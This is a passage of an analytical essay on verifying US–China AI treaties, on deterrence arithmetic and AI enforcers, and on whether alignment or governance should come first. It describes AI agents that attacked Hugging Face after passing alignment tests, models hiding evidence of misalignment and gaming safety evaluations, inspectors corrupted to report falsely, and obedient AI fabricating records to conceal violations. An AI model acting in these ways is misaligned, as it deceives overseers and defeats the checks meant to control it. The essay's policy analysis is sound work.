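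A treaty would be much more demanding than Duddu and He's experiments, which used public texts and models with only 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their system reads every record in a database on each search, so that nobody can learn anything from which ones it opens. They consider this too slow for more than 100,000 records, and a large data centre probably produces far more. With a leak rate of 3%, a rival who could make 50 independent attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once, which is a good reason to restrict an inspector's answers to yes or no.

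Users also have to trust the hardware manufacturer, such as Intel or Nvidia. Both are American, so China would have an obvious objection. Duddu and He did not try to defend against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from physical clues such as a chip's power use. These attacks would be a serious threat if the sealed computer stood in a rival's data centre for months.

### Chips, data centres and whistleblowers

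An AI inspector can examine only the records it receives. A country could hand over honest records from one data centre while training a forbidden model in another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore proposes six layers of verification and stresses that methods should make up for each other's weaknesses.

Counting chips is one way to find a hidden project. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make the most advanced ones. Suppose a country has bought a million chips and inspectors find 950,000 at its declared sites. The missing 50,000 may be broken or resold, but the country has to explain where they went.

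An AI inspector could also help monitor data centres. Large ones are hard to hide, and inspectors could visit or install instruments to record how the chips are used. It is harder to tell what the chips are computing, since the same ones can train a forbidden model or run a permitted chatbot. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute acknowledges that it is difficult to separate benign AI work from dangerous work. An AI inspector would be most useful for this task, because it could read the code without revealing it to a rival.

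Whistleblowers can expose a project that appears in no records. They need protection from their own government and a safe way to contact inspectors, both of which are easier to promise in a treaty than to provide.

None of these methods has to be very good if they fail independently. Three methods that each have a 40% chance of catching a violation would together have a 78% chance. But a country that hides its chips well will probably also choose its staff carefully, so the true figure would be lower.

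In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that many ideal technical solutions were not yet feasible, but that greater access, such as physical inspections, could often replace them. The table combines their judgement with the later work on private inspection.

| Method | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Visiting declared data centres | Possible now, if governments allow it |
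| Counting chips | Possible with access to sites and sales records, but hidden stocks are a problem |
| Telling forbidden training from permitted work | Uncertain |
| Questioning a small set of secret documents | Working prototype in 2026 |
| An inspector on hardware that both rivals trust | Thought experiment |
| AI that enforces a treaty by force | Proposal only |

The most mature verification methods depend more on permission than on technology. Governments could begin visits and chip counts before any alignment breakthrough, and AI inspectors could later reduce how much human inspectors need to see.

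### When cheating pays

A country that cares only about its own gains and losses will comply if the gain from cheating is smaller than the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. Suppose the gain is 80 and the penalty is 120. Better detection then changes the decision:

| Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Decision | Penalty needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24 | Cheat | More than 400 |
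| 80% | 96 | Comply | More than 100 |

The country changes its mind at a detection rate of about 67%. Raising detection from 20% to 80% also cuts the penalty needed by three quarters, which matters because severe penalties are dangerous to impose. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to halt the most dangerous AI development. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of such an agreement lists sanctions and restrictions on assets, and allows narrow cyber and military operations against facilities if nothing else works. Better detection would make it easier to rely on milder penalties and avoid sabotage and strikes that might start a war.

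The gain of 80 comes from the earlier example of a state with a 95% chance of controlling its superintelligence. With a 50% chance of control, the same project was worth −100, so the state had no reason to cheat. Alignment therefore creates the incentive to cheat that an AI inspector has to deter. If a controlled superintelligence were worth 200 to the state instead of 100, the gain from cheating would be 175. A penalty of 120 would then fail to deter cheating even if detection were certain.

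Detection also has to come early enough for other countries to respond. A state that already has a decisive advantage can ignore sanctions, so catching it then does not count toward the 80%. Restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model also depends on how soon a firm sees its rival's hidden progress.

False alarms weaken deterrence because a country may be punished even if it complies. It therefore gains from cheating if the benefit exceeds the penalty multiplied by the difference between the detection rate and the false alarm rate. Suppose the benefit is 80 and the penalty is 120. With 80% detection and 20% false alarms, cheating adds 0.6 × 120 = 72 to the expected penalty, which is less than 80, so the country cheats. If false alarms fall to 10%, cheating adds 84 and the country complies. Human investigators could reduce false alarms by checking any AI report of cheating before other governments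 acted on it, but they would then see some of the secrets that the AI was supposed to protect.

### Whom the inspector serves

An AI inspector that faithfully obeys the American government would not reassure China. It might secretly copy Chinese research or report a false violation whenever Washington wanted an excuse for sanctions. Both governments need evidence that the inspector follows the agreed instructions and that neither government can secretly give it new ones.

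The countries could use an open model, which each side's experts could study for as long as they liked. But Shumailov and colleagues warn that open models make it easier to prepare deceptive inputs. A cheater could run its own copy of the inspector and keep altering the records until the copy found nothing wrong. A secret model would prevent this, but then at least one side would have to trust a machine it had not examined. As a compromise, both sides could approve many models and pick one at random just before each inspection.

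Each country could also bring its own inspector, much as Bostrom suggested comparing several oracles. This works if the inspectors are honest. If they are merely loyal to their own countries, the American one may always report a violation and the Chinese one never, so their disagreement would not show whether a violation had occurred.

A LessWrong post, *freeing thucydides*, suggests that advanced AIs could solve the problem by training a successor together, inspecting each other's weights and keeping the weights in joint custody. It concedes that inspecting a model's weights does not show how the model will behave, that one side could subtly sabotage the successor, and that "every verification mechanism is itself something that must be verified". Still, it argues that countries need only enough verification to make an agreement better than the alternative. The deterrence arithmetic supports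 this, since an 80% detection rate can be enough. But uncertainty about the inspector lowers the effective rate. If the other side sees a 25% chance that a cheater has corrupted the inspector, 80% detection becomes 60%, which is too low to deter the country in the example.

An alignment method would therefore help much more if outsiders could confirm that it had worked. A company might trust its own AI because it knows how it trained the model, but a rival government would need evidence that did not depend on the company's word.

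### How obedient AI helps cheaters

An obedient AI will help conceal a violation if its operator tells it to. It could fabricate years of consistent records for a data centre, disguise training runs as ordinary commercial work, or search the inspector's hardware for weaknesses. Claude Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws would be equally useful for breaking into a sealed computer and for protecting it.

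AI could also reduce the number of people who know about a secret project. If 200 people work on it and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. If obedient AI replaces all but 20 of them, the chance falls to 18%.

Faster research gives inspectors less time to find secret projects. If they have a 12.5% chance of finding a project each month, they will find 80% of projects that last a year, but only 33% of those that last three months. The expected penalty in the example then falls from 96 to about 40, and cheating becomes worthwhile again. To find 80% of the three-month projects, the inspectors would need a 42% chance of success each month.

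It is unclear whether AI will help inspectors or cheaters more. Cheaters have to hide chips, buildings and power supplies, and AI cannot make these disappear. But inspectors have to be right about many sites, while a cheater needs them to miss only one. Large projects will probably remain easier to find than small ones, so better algorithms that reduce the need for large projects would hamper inspectors as well as leave saboteurs without a target.

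### Promises that AI carries out

Countries also break agreements by failing to punish violations. Sanctions hurt the country that imposes them, and leaders may lose their nerve. If there is an 80% chance of detecting a violation but only a 50% chance that anyone will then impose the penalty of 120, the expected penalty is 48. An AI that always punished detected violations would raise this to 96 and restore deterrence.

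*freeing thucydides* argues that an AI enforcer could remove a major cause of war. Rivals would nearly always do better by making a deal than by fighting, but a rising power cannot prove that it will keep its promises once it is stronger. Courts and police enforce contracts within a country, but great powers have no equivalent. An AI that controls weapons might enforce agreements between them by following fixed rules indefinitely. The post predicts that leaders will accept this partly because they will already depend on AI to run their armed forces.

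MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly suggest that two countries could bind their automated militaries to a treaty. They note that the treaty could last indefinitely, even if both countries came to regret it. A country could also commit itself to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliation would hurt it too. The same technology could make threats more credible. Rendall and colleagues expect binding commitments to make coercion possible as well as cooperation. For example, an aggressor could order its AI to attack unless a neighbour gave up territory, and then give up the power to cancel the order.

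Automatic punishment also depends on accurate inspections. With monthly inspections and a false alarm rate of 1%, an honest country has a 70% chance of at least one false accusation within ten years. If the system had only frozen some assets, an appeal could reverse the mistake, but it could not reverse a missile launch.

Intent alignment alone does not make a promise binding. If a president orders an intent-aligned army of drones to obey a treaty and later orders it to attack, it will attack. The treaty would bind the president only if the drones put it above the president's later orders. The other country would then have to verify that the entire army would do this, including weapons it had never seen, which is much harder than verifying one sealed computer.

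If neither government could overrule the AI, they would also come close to the loss of control they wanted to avoid. They could reduce this danger by letting the AI accept new instructions only when both governments approved them, but then either could block a necessary correction. And *freeing thucydides* warns that if the AI served the leaders personally, they could agree to take everyone else's wealth and make the arrangement permanent.

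### Whether the tools would arrive in time

Someone could win the race before treaty bots exist. One reader of *freeing thucydides* objected that the post needed to show that AI would improve coordination faster than it increased the risk of someone "taking it all". The post acknowledges that one actor might gain a decisive advantage while others were still designing and verifying a deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that if problems are left for aligned superintelligence to solve, people could use less advanced AI to seize power first, and would then control the superintelligence that was supposed to stop them.

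This objection is much stronger against an AI that controls weapons than against one that reads records. An inspector does not have to be superintelligent, and Duddu and He's prototype used models that were small even for 2026. Governments could start by having an AI inspector check a single claim about a few documents, with human inspectors nearby. *freeing thucydides* also expects agreements to start small and grow.

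A reliable alignment method could make cheating on a treaty attractive as soon as governments trusted it. If the chance of detection were still 20% at that point, an existing treaty would stop deterring cheating until inspection improved. Chip counts and secure hardware take years to set up, and most of that work does not depend on solving alignment.

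## Whether to align AI first or govern it first

If obedient AI makes races more dangerous, it matters whether governments limit AI before or after researchers solve alignment. Some people want alignment solved as soon as possible, whatever happens to the race. John Nay, who works on AI and law, wants AI to learn society's values before it learns to obey individuals. The Future of Life Institute wants a ban on superintelligence until scientists and the public both accept it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants limits that loosen as AI becomes safer.

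### Alignment first

The case for aligning AI first is that a misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone, no matter who built it or how good their aims were. People who survive a race to obedient AI can still bargain with its owners or resist them.

One of Nay's readers explained why many researchers start here. Some of them think that a sufficiently powerful AI, trained with current methods, would seek power or cheat on whatever goal its developers gave it. The reader mentioned a test case from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in which an AI must produce two strawberries identical down to their cells without causing a disaster. Developers who can't get a powerful AI to do that safely can't get it to uphold a constitution either.

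Supporters of aligning AI first also hope that aligned AI will help with the remaining problems. Another reader suggested that a thoughtful, altruistic team could use an obedient AGI to speed up its own moral reasoning and work out a fair way to combine people's values. This depends entirely on who owns the AGI, and in Herd's scenario the most ruthless owner wins.

Researchers would also have to recognise whether they had succeeded. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) warned that AI companies may think they have solved a problem when they have only applied "some duct tape that will fall off later". The agents that attacked Hugging Face had gone through alignment training and received reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests. Kokotajlo also expects misalignment to become harder to notice, partly because models' written reasoning is getting harder to monitor and models are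 becoming skilled enough at hacking to hide the evidence.

### Nay's argument for society first

John Nay's *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that solving intent alignment first may increase the total risk of an existential catastrophe. Many people with incompatible aims will have AGIs, which will act on those aims much faster than courts, elections or diplomacy can settle the conflicts. Nay does not think the AGIs can settle them either, because the people affected have to accept the process and have no reason to trust one run by somebody else's AI.

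Nay's claim about which should come first is based on incentives. People who already own obedient AGIs would lose power if AI started to serve society as a whole, so they would try to block that change. Their advantage over everyone else would probably keep growing. Aligning AI with society first could help prevent obedient AGIs from appearing or limit the harm they do.

The alternative, which Nay calls societal alignment, is AI that takes its values from democratic processes run by humans. It could learn them from legislation, regulations, court opinions and feedback from legal experts, and update them as the law changes. Such an AI would presumably refuse illegal orders.

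One of Nay's readers argued that strong intent alignment already includes societal alignment, since nearly every request implies that the AI should not disrupt society. Nay answered that many people do want to disrupt it. Another reader thought that distributing AI widely might be enough to stop a few people from gaining all the power. Nay expected conflict among several powerful owners, an outcome between wide distribution and a single well-meaning owner.

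The objection about power-seeking is harder to answer. Nay replied that it applies at least as much to intent alignment, because one person's instructions are less comprehensive and less carefully drafted than a body of law. That may be so, but it does not show that societal alignment can come first. Building an AI that reliably follows the law requires a reliable way to give an AI any goal at all, and a developer with such a method could use it to make an AI that obeys a dictator. The two problems probably share most of their technical work. Nay's order would then require developers to apply the method to society's values before anyone applied it to their own values, which is unlikely to happen unless the law requires it.

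Aligning AI with society also requires choosing which society. Nay relies on American democratic institutions because the United States is the country most likely to build AGI. Other countries would have little reason to believe that an AGI aligned with American law was aligned with them, so they would still have a reason to race.

### Stopping until two conditions are met

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and ..." and "strong public buy-in".

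A solution to intent alignment could satisfy the first condition once enough scientists believed it worked, but it would not satisfy the second. Voters might still object to superintelligence because it would take their jobs or give a few executives too much power. The ban could therefore stay in place after people stopped fearing a loss of control, whereas a rule based only on technical safety would not.

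The two conditions are linked, however. Many people oppose superintelligence because they expect it to escape control, so an alignment breakthrough would probably win some of them over. The statement also does not specify how to measure public support or whose public counts. The Chinese government could announce that its citizens approved, and the American government would then have to decide whether to keep holding back its own companies.

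A ban's main weakness is that rival countries would have to verify it. A narrower law could start in one country. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal of 4 December 2026, would require independent safety tests before companies use or deploy dangerous AI systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones. The reasons it gives are cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and AI that evades human control. The first two dangers would remain even if every AI obeyed its operator, so there would still be a case for the tests.

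### Limits that follow the risk

The AI Futures Project wants governments to tie the speed of AI development to how safe it is. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, offer four tentative ways for the US government to do this:

- **A temporary pause.** Companies stop improving their models, including unreleased ones. They could, for example, spend all their computing power on serving customers.
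- **Shares of computing power.** A company spends at least 70% on serving customers and 25% on safety research that it publishes, which leaves 5% for making models more capable.
- **Older models for AI research.** A company may use a model to help with AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier.
- **A cap on risk.** Outside assessors estimate the risk that each company creates, and the government requires the company to stay below a limit.

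The group thinks the government could impose a pause almost immediately and work toward a cap on risk, which it considers the best option but the hardest to run well. Several assessors, with the same access to a company as its employees, would each estimate the existential risk from its operations over a set period, such as the next month. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and compare it with the limit. A company above the limit could slow down, withdraw a suspicious model from internal use, or switch to a safer but less efficient design. Under a system of fixed shares of computing power, it would get no credit for the last two.

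Lifland and colleagues illustrate the cap with the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. In their example, this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. They suppose that the cap could reduce the risk to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, they put the average risk at roughly 1% per company per month, which they call enormously high. For comparison, they cite the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

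A monthly cap also does not limit the total risk. Three companies that each run a 1% risk every month reach a combined risk of 40% after about 17 months and 66% after three years. If companies respond to the cap by taking longer, the government has to keep lowering it, or most of the benefit disappears.

The cap would only be as good as the estimates. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might undermine human control, and that good results on alignment tests may only mean that a model has learned to do well on them. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), a survey of experts, warns that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. Lifland and colleagues expect companies to press assessors to call their AI safe. They also worry about a hostile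 government, since it is harder to prove that an assessor's judgement was biased than that a company broke a rule about computing power.

A cap in the United States alone could provide only limited time. Lifland and colleagues put the American lead at about four to eight months. They estimate that China would need longer than that, about a year, to catch up if American companies stopped, because it learns so much from American models. An international agreement could provide years or even decades, but it would need stronger verification, and both countries would have to accept the same assessors.

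In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe such an agreement in a scenario called Plan A, which they recommend but do not predict. The United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Chips not used for AI research would pile up during the delay and could cause a sudden burst of progress if the deal collapsed. The plan therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", a threat to each side's AI computing power meant to discourage either side from breaking the deal.

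*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomes the publicity about how companies train AI but objects that the plan doesn't explain how governments would decide what to allow, though it explains in detail how they would see what every chip was doing. If American assessors put a training run's risk at 0.5% a month and Chinese assessors put it at 3%, the two governments would need a rule for settling the difference. Without one, the side that was behind could keep finding the leader's projects too risky.

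### After measured misalignment risk falls

The cap would mostly stop restraining companies if assessors came to believe that AI was aligned. Lifland and colleagues intend this, and want companies to advance when there is a strong case that doing so is safe, because more capable AI could then help with safety research and improve institutions. Their worked example counts only the risk of AI takeover.

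Suppose a company moving at full speed creates a 2% monthly risk of AI takeover, and the risk is proportional to its speed. If the government caps the risk at 1% a month, the company can go at only half speed. If a new alignment method then cuts the full-speed risk to 0.4%, the company can go at full speed. But suppose the cap also covers the risk that people will use the company's AI to start a war or seize power, which is 0.8% a month at full speed and also proportional to speed. The total full-speed risk is then 1.2%, so the cap still slows the company, but only to about 83% of full speed.

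| Measure | Effect once assessors judge misalignment risk to be low |
|---|---|
| Cap on the risk of AI takeover | Seldom limits anyone |
| Cap that also counts war, misuse and seizure of power | May still limit companies |
| Fixed shares of computing power | Still apply until the government changes them |
| Only older models in AI research | Still applies until the government changes it |
| Publication of all AI research | Still shows rivals what each company is doing |

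A wider cap would be hard to administer. Assessors inside a company can examine its models, but they cannot easily estimate how likely a president is to misuse them. The government that set the cap might be the main danger, and it would have little reason to count the risk from its own conduct.

The rest of Plan A depends less on misalignment. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo is worried about five huge problems, including mass unemployment, a third world war and AI that nobody can control. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* predicts that even if companies align their AIs, a tiny group, or possibly one person, could control the world's only superintelligences for some months. The plan is meant to prevent this through public research and competition among many companies. One of the plan's authors told critics on LessWrong that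 the team had really tried to reduce concentration of power. These measures would still serve a purpose after an alignment breakthrough, but governments frightened mainly by rogue AI might no longer be willing to support them. In *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the American president proposes the deal after several alarming incidents convince the government that the situation is out of control.

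### How much the second danger has to grow

Let m be the chance that misaligned AI causes a catastrophe, and u the chance that people cause one with obedient AI if misaligned AI has not already done so. The total risk is

m + (1 − m) × u.

Suppose m is 40% and u is 10%, so the total is 46%. If alignment research cuts m to 10% and nothing else changes, the total falls to 19%. But obedient AI may intensify the race and raise u. The total returns to 46% only if u rises to 40%, so alignment progress does net harm only if it more than quadruples the danger from obedient AI.

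The result depends heavily on the starting risk. In each row of the table, research removes three quarters of the misalignment risk. The last two columns show how high u must rise before the research does net harm.

| Misalignment risk before | After | If u starts at 10% | If u starts at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 19% | 72% | 78% |
| 40% | 10% | 40% | 53% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 17% | 35% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 11% | 31% |

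Someone who starts with a 75% misalignment risk, as in the AI Futures Project's example, should want alignment progress under almost any assumption about the race. At 2%, an increase of less than two percentage points in the other danger cancels the benefit, mainly because there is so little misalignment risk to remove. For comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert saw a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI advances rapidly, where a catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. That figure covers AI catastrophes of every kind, so the misalignment part should be smaller.

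These numbers are all illustrative. With risk compensation, m would fall by less, so a smaller rise in u would cancel the gain.

The calculation also treats every catastrophe as equally bad. If a war or a dictatorship is half as bad as being wiped out by misaligned AI, the break-even point in the 40% row rises from 40% to 73%. The table as it stands fits the view that a permanent dictatorship is as bad as extinction. Disagreement about the order of work therefore comes partly from different values, so more data about AI would not settle it.

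The table supports doing alignment research first while misalignment risk is high, and shifting effort toward governance as the risk falls. But treaties and inspections take years to set up, so governments that wait until AI is well aligned will start too late. The two kinds of work also overlap. Amodei writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back. A legal limit can therefore reduce m directly.

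### Sharing, delaying or withholding a solution

A researcher who discovered a reliable alignment method would have to decide who should get it. One of Nay's readers thought there might be a compelling argument for withholding a full solution if corporations and bad actors could easily use it and AI was advancing slowly enough to give them time to build their own powerful systems.

The usual objection to withholding an alignment method is that it leaves the least careful developer least safe. Suppose a careful developer and a careless one are equally likely to build a very powerful AI first, and the careful one discovers the method. The table shows the risk of a misalignment catastrophe depending on which of them builds the AI first.

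| Who uses the method | Careful developer first | Careless developer first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Only the careful developer | 3% | 50% | 26.5% |
| Both | 3% | 20% | 11.5% |

Most of the benefit of sharing the method comes from giving it to the careless developer. If the danger from obedient AI is 10% when the method stays private, sharing is the better choice unless it raises that danger above about 25%. Withholding would work better if the careless developer were waiting for the method before going ahead, but a very careless developer would not wait for safety.

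A large lead weakens the case for sharing. If the careful developer has a 95% chance of being first and the danger from obedient AI is 10%, sharing does net harm once it raises that danger to just over 11%. Leaders who are confident of winning therefore have a better argument for secrecy, but they may also be the most likely to overestimate their lead and their own good intentions.

As a compromise, a company could keep the method private until governments had agreed on limits. But a rival might steal the method or discover it independently, and the company would have trouble proving that it worked without letting outsiders examine it. If the method was the kind of temporary patch that Kokotajlo describes, secrecy would make that harder to discover.

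Plan A takes the opposite approach. *total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls sharing all AI research the plan's main mechanism for deciding what to regulate. In their American proposal, Lifland and colleagues would apply the publication requirement only to safety research, partly to stop companies from disguising other work as safety. A company that used its safety budget to make models more capable would pay the whole cost and have to share the results with every competitor. But companies would avoid testing their most advanced systems if they had to reveal how these worked, so too much openness could make the research less useful. They would therefore start with about 5% of computing power, let auditors approve some redactions, and raise the share to 25% if the arrangement produced useful safety work.

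What a company shares also matters. Evidence that current methods fail, such as a test that exposes hidden misalignment, helps every developer and gives none of them a reason to speed up. Cotra wants such evidence made public so that outsiders can develop safety standards without relying on companies' private judgement. But a method that makes AI more obedient also helps its users compete. Governments could offer such a method to rivals that accept limits and inspections. Threatening to withhold it from rivals that refuse would be a weak threat, because an accident with their AI could kill people everywhere.
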